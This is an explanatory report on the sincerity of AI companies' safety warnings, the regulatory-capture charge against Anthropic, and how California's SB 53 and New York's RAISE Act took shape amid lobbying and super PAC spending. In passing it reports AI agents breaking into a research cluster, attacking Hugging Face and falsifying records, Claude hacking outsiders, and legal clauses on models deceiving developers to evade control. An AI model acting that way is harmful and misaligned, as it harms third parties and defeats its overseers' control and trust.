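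Several of these explanations can be true of the same company. Amodei wrote openly about the effect on recruitment in his November essay, saying that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. His first essay on pacing appeared four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, which fits the staff explanation, but Amodei had already signed the employees' statement in July.

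A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still have a reason to keep building it. Amodei argues that if careful developers stopped, authoritarian governments might get powerful AI first. He also argues that a leading company can pull the whole industry towards safer habits, which he calls a "race to the top". He has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

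This argument justifies most of what an ordinary commercial company would do anyway, such as raising money, buying chips and releasing the best model on the market, so those actions don't help an outsider tell whether a company is sincere. The useful evidence comes from decisions in which safety and profit conflict.

### How far a warning should move a listener

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit what the listener knows, 200 are dangerous and 800 are not.

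A listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real can picture 1,000 possible worlds, 200 dangerous and 800 safe. If a company would warn with probability 0.8 when the danger is real, it warns in 160 of the dangerous worlds. If it would also warn with probability 0.4 when there is no danger, perhaps to attract customers, it warns in 320 of the safe ones. The company therefore warns in 480 worlds, of which 160 are dangerous, so hearing a warning should raise the listener's belief in the danger from 20% to 33%.

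Now suppose that the company does something expensive, such as shelving a profitable model. It would do this with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The company would therefore shelve the model in 100 dangerous worlds and 40 safe ones, so a listener who started at 20% should move to 71%. The costly act is less likely than the warning in both kinds of world, but it is much better evidence because it is ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, while the warning was only twice as likely.

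If the company has the chance to make such a sacrifice and doesn't, belief in its warning should fall to about 12%, because 100 dangerous worlds and 760 safe ones remain.

More warnings should raise belief only if they bring new information. With the same probabilities as before, belief would rise to 67% if three companies investigated the danger separately and all warned of it. If all three had instead read the same test result, and would have all warned or all kept quiet, the second and third warnings would leave belief at 33%.

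Real warnings about AI are somewhere in between. Amodei and many others were reacting to the same attack on Hugging Face, and researchers move between the companies, as Coxon did. So the 1,171 signatures on the employees' statement are much weaker evidence than 1,171 separate investigations would be. A listener can ask what each person has seen that the others have not, and by that test Evan Hubinger's remark about the missing alignment plan is stronger evidence than another signature.

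The example also combines the question of whether a company's leaders believe their own warning with the question of whether the warning is true. A sacrifice is evidence that they believe it, but they could still be wrong. The same applies to Coxon's resignation, which was a sacrifice for him.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry, or some firms in it, shapes rules to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The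 Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. He objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most advanced models.

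Exemptions like these are a good answer to the claim about start-ups, because an exempt firm has nothing to comply with. They are less help to a firm growing towards the threshold. Kahn concedes that large companies find compliance easier, but compares AI with restaurants. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Chains probably cope better with the paperwork, but the public is better off with food safety rules.

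Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI have reasons to prefer light regulation. This doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount Sacks's objections too.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, raises an objection that exemptions don't address. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, because the government would require other companies to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already has. Karpf also expects Amodei to revise the proposals whenever they get in the company's way. He would rather see agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

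The plan would also suit Anthropic because a common limit on the rate of progress would tend to keep the companies in their current order, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Altman and Musk endorsed the essay, which would be odd if the plan mainly burdened Anthropic's rivals. They might, though, welcome rules that protected all the leading companies from newcomers.

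Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has asked for compulsory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But Karpf's more modest point still holds. A person can be sincere and still prefer, without noticing, the version of safety that burdens his own company least.

### What the companies have given up

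In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, published nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei replied with a list of decisions from the past year that had been good for safety and expensive for the company. His list included strict biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model, a clash with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

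Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who often criticizes the company, agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost. But he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public couldn't see. If a company had no real choice, its decision is poor evidence of what it believes.

Most of the items on Amodei's list also concern misuse rather than loss of control. Biological safeguards stop people from making weapons with Claude, and refusing Chinese customers keeps the technology from an authoritarian state. These measures are evidence that Anthropic takes some risks seriously at its own expense, but a company could adopt both without believing that loss of control is a real danger.

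#### Embedded evaluators

Letting outside evaluators into the company has more to do with loss of control. Anthropic promised this in September before any agreement with its rivals, and OpenAI followed (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). By 20 October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

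The arrangement soon produced a disagreement over the part of Anthropic's August risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). A company that wanted only a favourable review would probably have chosen a less critical reviewer.

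Anthropic gives up less than it seems to, though, because it can still remove confidential material from what METR publishes, as it did in METR's October study of its research. METR at least has the right to disclose that material is missing.

Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work without the force of law. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against this, but it came within weeks of the evaluators' arrival, and Karpf is worried about what happens over years. Anthropic also wants the law to require embedded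 evaluators, which would address part of his objection.

#### Delaying a share sale

On 11 September 2026 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. He called it an "ill-advised moment" because of "everything happening with safety", as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Delaying a listing can cost a company and its owners a lot of money, so the decision looks like a strong signal that his concern is sincere.

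But for months, people had expected OpenAI to wait until 2027. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, traces three successive explanations for the date. OpenAI's finance chief had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In June the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, and the third explanation was safety. Stan adds that the safety explanation could still be true. But OpenAI would probably have waited whether or not it was worried, so the delay should hardly change anybody's mind.

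Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, and trading was due to start on 19 November. Karpf had concluded in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The sale is some evidence that the company's warnings are insincere, but not strong evidence, because a sincere company would also need the money if it thought it had to stay at the front of the field to do any good. Pressure from shareholders would come after the sale, and The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) suggested that the company might struggle to balance its mission with the demands of the market.

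OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice after the July attack, when it paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it installed new controls. Those delays matter to a company racing its competitors. But OpenAI had just learned that its own agents had broken into one of its research clusters, and even a company that cared only about protecting its property would want to fix that.

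#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of self-imposed rules on the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. The policy used to commit the company to pausing, alone if necessary, when it could not show that the risk was acceptable, but a new version dropped that commitment in February 2026.

The argument for the change is that a company that paused alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker promises speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their promises again. Amodei defends the new version as necessary for flexibility. Heidy Khlaaf, in comments published by the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

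A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until it applies, so the original pledge was always a weaker signal than an actual pause. Anyone who trusted Anthropic more because of the pledge should now take back that extra trust. People who really feared AI might also conclude that pausing alone was useless, so the change doesn't prove that the company was insincere. Seven months later, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, which is consistent with that view but is also what we would expect from a company that found its promise inconvenient.

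In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that AI companies in general, including Anthropic, were backing away from their safety pledges. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all trying to work with the military, which AI companies had once broadly prohibited. If every company loosens its promises at the same time, competition is a more likely cause than the character of any one chief executive.

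#### Lobbying

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and politically risky to support, and that it argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Alex Bores says OpenAI lobbied to weaken New York's law.

In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways than a bill already before Congress and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. It looks like an attempt to avoid harsher rules.

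Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft only put the company's published proposals into legal language, at the request of policymakers. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that the text a company circulates is what it is asking for. Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though Anthropic's next draft bill will be a better test than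 the essay of whether the company holds to them.

Another item on Calvin's list is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory. Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. A company trying to avoid embarrassment or harsher rules might well blame a misconfiguration, but one using fear to get strict rules would hardly do so.

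### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The centre had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement complained that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single the company out because it presents itself as the safety company and, in their view, uses that reputation to win investors, employees and political influence.

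Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a "rare coalition". They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Their range of opinion makes the criticism of Anthropic harder to dismiss as one faction's grievance. But the statement is little help in judging the danger itself, because the signatories disagree about it.

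*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges from the centre's announcement: that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is a matter of record. The third fairly describes parts of the October draft but leaves out SB 53. It is also nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wants too much regulation. Both complaints could be partly right if the company favours rules strict enough to matter but loose enough for it to accept.

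The charge of racing is the most serious, and Amodei partly concedes it. In his November essay he wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denied that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a footnote he added that a company that is behind can still influence the others, though less powerfully.

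That footnote weakens the case for being first. It is also hard to reconcile with another item on Calvin's list, Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz argues that a company that races to lead makes its rivals race too, which isn't worth it if even the best company's safety work is inadequate. Amodei can reply that the others would be racing anyway. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic, so evidence is unlikely to settle this part of the dispute.

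### Whether a self-interested warning can be true

A company that sells AI may have a financial motive for warning about its dangers, but the warning may still be true. The sensible response is to look for independent evidence of the danger.

People can check some of the evidence about AI in this way. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word that it happened, and outside investigators have read the agents' messages. METR's measurements of what models can do don't depend on the companies' essays either. With predictions about much more capable systems, which nobody can inspect yet, a listener has to rely more on the judgement of people who build AI, so those people's interests matter more.

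A listener can distrust a warning without taking it as evidence of safety. Someone who thinks that companies "would say that anyway", whether or not the danger was real, should ignore their warnings and, in the example, stay at 20%. To go below 20%, the listener would have to think that companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger. That is possible, since a company that had found something alarming might keep quiet to protect its share price. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and that should lead them to look for other evidence rather than feel safer.

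A financial interest is a reason to give less weight to reassurances as well as warnings. Mark Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, and his company would lose money if governments imposed one.

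## How public pressure becomes law, and what stops it

In polls, large majorities support testing AI models before release, but at the start of 2026 no American law required it. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. California and New York had passed laws, but these mostly required companies to publish safety plans and report the worst accidents. In both states the legislature had first passed a stricter bill, which the governor either vetoed or insisted on rewriting.

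### Three theories of how a problem becomes law

John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three processes run more or less separately: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes, for example after an election. A law becomes likely when the three come together, a moment he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so there is rarely time to draft a good proposal after one opens. If Kingdon is right, alarm about AI won't produce a law by itself, and when a window opens, legislators will use whatever text is ready.

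Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, such as earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These events are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and politicians and the public learn of them at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil-spill law that it had failed to agree on for more than a decade. Birkland found that such events mainly help groups that have been losing an argument, by giving them a reason to reopen it. We should therefore expect strict AI rules to follow a visible accident if somebody has already organised to take advantage of one.

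Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in a 1972 article about the environment. The public discovers a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, then learns what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest as other problems come along. Downs thought agencies and programmes set up at the height of the alarm usually outlast it. This suggests that supporters of AI regulation have a limited time to act after each scare, and that whatever they set up in that time matters more than how alarmed people were.

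All three theories are easy to apply after the fact, especially Kingdon's, because a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political opening behind a law that passed. A fairer test is to look for cases that don't fit them. A detailed law drafted from scratch in the weeks after a scare would count against Kingdon, and a law passed when public interest was low would count against a simple reading of Downs.

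### Why a large majority can lose

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. Safer AI would benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so most people leave the campaigning to others. A strict licensing law might cost a single AI company hundreds of millions of dollars, easily enough to justify hiring lobbyists.

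A legislator can lose votes by backing a rule that most voters want if its opponents are more likely to vote on the issue. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want a safety rule and 10,000 oppose it, and that 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents care enough to change their vote over it. A legislator who backs the rule gains 700 votes and loses 1,000. If 2% of supporters cared that much instead of 1%, the legislator would gain 1,400 votes and still lose only 1,000, even though nobody had changed their mind about the rule.

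Low salience can also help supporters of regulation, because when few voters are watching, a few campaigners and one determined legislator can get a bill a long way. This is roughly what happened in California.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. It would also have required developers to be able to switch those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

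Three campaign groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that much of Silicon Valley opposed it, including OpenAI. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The three groups then issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

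In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. It would have applied strict rules to large models even when they did something trivial, and exempted small, specialised models that were just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". But he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and that it might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing.

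Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. According to the text in AGORA, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, which suggests that the size of models was not his real objection to the earlier bill. SB 53 puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. It drops SB 1047's liability for harm and its requirement that developers be able to switch a model off.

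Large developers must instead publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must not make misleading statements about those risks, and roughly every three months they must send the state a summary of any they have found in models they use internally. The preamble lists loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

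The changes between the two bills match the companies' objections better than the governor's, but that is only circumstantial evidence that lobbying caused them. A better-documented source for the new text is the expert working group that Newsom set up after the veto, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in June 2025. SB 53 includes all three, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a "weaker sequel" that tried to turn the group's recommendations into law. Lobbying might still have influenced how ambitious the group thought it could be, but nobody has shown this.

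### New York: how the RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report each "safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and Governor Kathy Hochul used it as one in her opening proposal, which replaced almost the entire RAISE Act with California's text.

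City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, won back before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. They kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California. Companies must explain in detail how they "handle" risks, a slightly firmer word than California's "approach". The law also creates a state office to enforce it, funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

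The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a clause that would have covered companies based on what they spent on computing rather than on their revenue. That clause would have covered more Chinese AI companies, as well as AI companies that had raised billions from investors but had few sales.

Bores blamed the changes on lobbying by "OpenAI, Bloomberg, and a16z" (Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for a weaker bill. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital interests of trying to write their own safety laws.

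The wording proves where Hochul's text came from, but not why she chose it. She may have wanted to please donors. She may also have thought that the same rules in two large states would be easier for companies to follow and harder for the federal government to attack. Letters between the companies and her office might show her reasons. Most of the public accusations come from the sponsors, who had just lost clauses they cared about.

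### What companies have to report

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm in the main definition | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
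| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalties | $10 million to $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The change in the definition of an incident matters more than the drop in the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50, which makes the later texts look stricter. Under the June 2025 bill, a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of mass harm could count as a safety incident, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list of four reportable events, three of which require actual harm.

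The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and the figures of 50 people and $1 billion apply here. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The third is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), if this kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

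News reports that mention only the threshold of 50 deaths make the laws sound weaker than they are, since one injury can be enough to require a report. But early warnings are likely to be accidents that injure nobody, and a company doesn't have to report those unless the damage passes $1 billion or the model has deceived its developer in this way.

The deception clause comes closest to covering the attack on Hugging Face, because some of the agents falsified records, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law would not have helped in any case, because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under laws like these "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Bores said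 the legislature's version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. He is probably right, since hundreds of agents had acted on their own against another company.

Even a reported incident may stay secret. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and promise only an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Officials may learn a lot from the reports, but an accident the public never hears about cannot become one of Birkland's focusing events.

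### The fight over pre-emption

While the states were writing these laws, the AI industry's allies in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republican Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium for the Senate so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Republican governors, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, and campaigners for children's online safety objected.

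Public opinion favored the objectors. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a May 2025 poll in which nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium, and 81% said Congress should not stop states from protecting children online. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power and chose which polls to include, but the figures fit what other pollsters found about pre-emption.

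Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for laws that protect musicians from AI imitations. She then withdrew her support. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

The vote count makes opposition in the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium because by then it was going to fail and he had no reason to be on the losing side. Several other senators in the majority still supported pre-empting state laws. The vote shows that a broad moratorium with nothing to replace those laws could not survive public scrutiny, but it doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

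Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, in the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts in federal broadband funding. Congress had rejected something similar five months earlier, but an executive order needs no vote, so no legislator had to defend it to voters.

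A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order left SB 53 unchanged. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. City & State quotes a social media post in which she claimed to care about protecting people from AI's harms and accused Washington of not caring. The order may have made signing more attractive to Hochul, a Democrat, because she could present it as defiance of Trump. It may also have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but this is harder to detect because bills that are never introduced leave no record.

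### How well the theories fit

Kingdon's theory best explains how these laws came about, because nobody wrote any of them from scratch in response to a scare. Wiener had been working on his since before the veto, the working group gave Newsom a version he could accept, and Hochul took up a text that was already written. Olson's theory better explains why the weaker text won each time, because companies with a lot to lose concentrated on the clauses that would have cost them most.

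The timing fits poorly with Downs's theory. Gallup found Americans less worried about AI in 2025 than in 2023, yet both governors signed in 2025. If laws depended on public alarm, they would have been more likely to pass in 2023. Part of his theory may still be right, since campaign groups that grew during the alarm of 2023 remained active two years later.

Birkland's theory has barely been tested on AI. No AI accident preceded these laws, so evidently a state can pass a disclosure law without one, but it is not yet clear whether stricter rules need an accident. The Hugging Face attack is the first serious candidate for the kind of event Birkland describes, because it was sudden and both voters and politicians could learn about it from the same announcement. But it killed nobody and produced no pictures like those of oil-covered seabirds in Alaska. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Bores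 was using it to argue for the clause he had lost, as Birkland would expect of somebody on the losing side.

### Who pays for each side

The campaign groups that want strict rules depend heavily on a few rich technology donors. The Center for AI Safety has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation (now called Coefficient Giving) funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute got most of its funds in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

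AI companies also lobby Congress directly. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The industry's executives and investors soon began putting far more than that into elections.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation, started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, WYSU (2026) put the total at more than $75 million. The lower figure may exclude money promised but not yet received, or may cover only the main committee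 rather than the whole network.

Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks the investors were reacting to Anthropic, which had been supporting one state bill after another.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit connected with the network. Dario Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stipulated that its donations must not go towards elections. This condition restricts election spending less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover other work and free up unrestricted donations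 for elections.

### Alex Bores's primary

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's June primary effectively decided the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Some of its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, instead of his AI law. The tactic made sense, because few voters would have turned against him for regulating AI, but it was rather brazen, since a co-founder of Palantir is one of the network's donors (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

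Groups that favour regulation spent much more to support Bores. Sataua puts spending by Public First alone at about $15 million, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all such groups. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

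It is hard to say what the money achieved. Lasher was already the favourite, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed, lost, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised after winning to pursue much the same rules. He told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

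The spending may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Bores warned during the campaign that it would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI (Newsday (2026)). Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She said one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but the winning side could use the result as a message to other candidates. If so, the message was mixed, because legislators learned that sponsoring an AI law can attract $8 million of hostile advertising but also twice as much in support.

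### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, mostly on primaries. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the super PAC networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The industry's largest spending on a close November race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost by about 51% to 47% to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint, whom the Leading the Future network supported with $590,000, also lost his race in Montana's 1st district.

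Public First did no better where it and Leading the Future backed opposing candidates. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, while Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $260,000 supporting Jared Moskowitz, the sitting congressman, who won by five points. Public First did back the winner of Nebraska's Senate race, the Republican Pete Ricketts.

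Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. The simplest explanation is that it was a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped them in key races, and Andrews mentioned it too. But Republicans could have lost in November 2026 for many reasons, and nobody has separated the effect of AI money from the rest.

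Both networks could still claim high win rates. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by then had won their primaries. Such figures mean little if a group mostly backs candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

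In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the year. If the money is meant to frighten legislators rather than win seats, it can have some effect without being spent, because every sponsor of an AI bill knows it is there.

### The case against early and state-by-state rules

Some opponents of the state laws want AI to be regulated nationally instead. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the right rules were needed urgently because companies were adopting AI so quickly. His network wants a single set of national rules. Without one, a company that sells software across the country would have to follow up to fifty different laws, which is expensive for a small firm. In practice, the strictest large state would also set the rules for everybody, since no developer wants to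 train a separate model for California. People in Ohio would then be subject to rules made by California legislators they can't vote out.

The argument about small firms is weak against the two existing laws, in California and New York, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. The patchwork of state laws is also smaller than opponents predicted, because New York copied California's law and both states can accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

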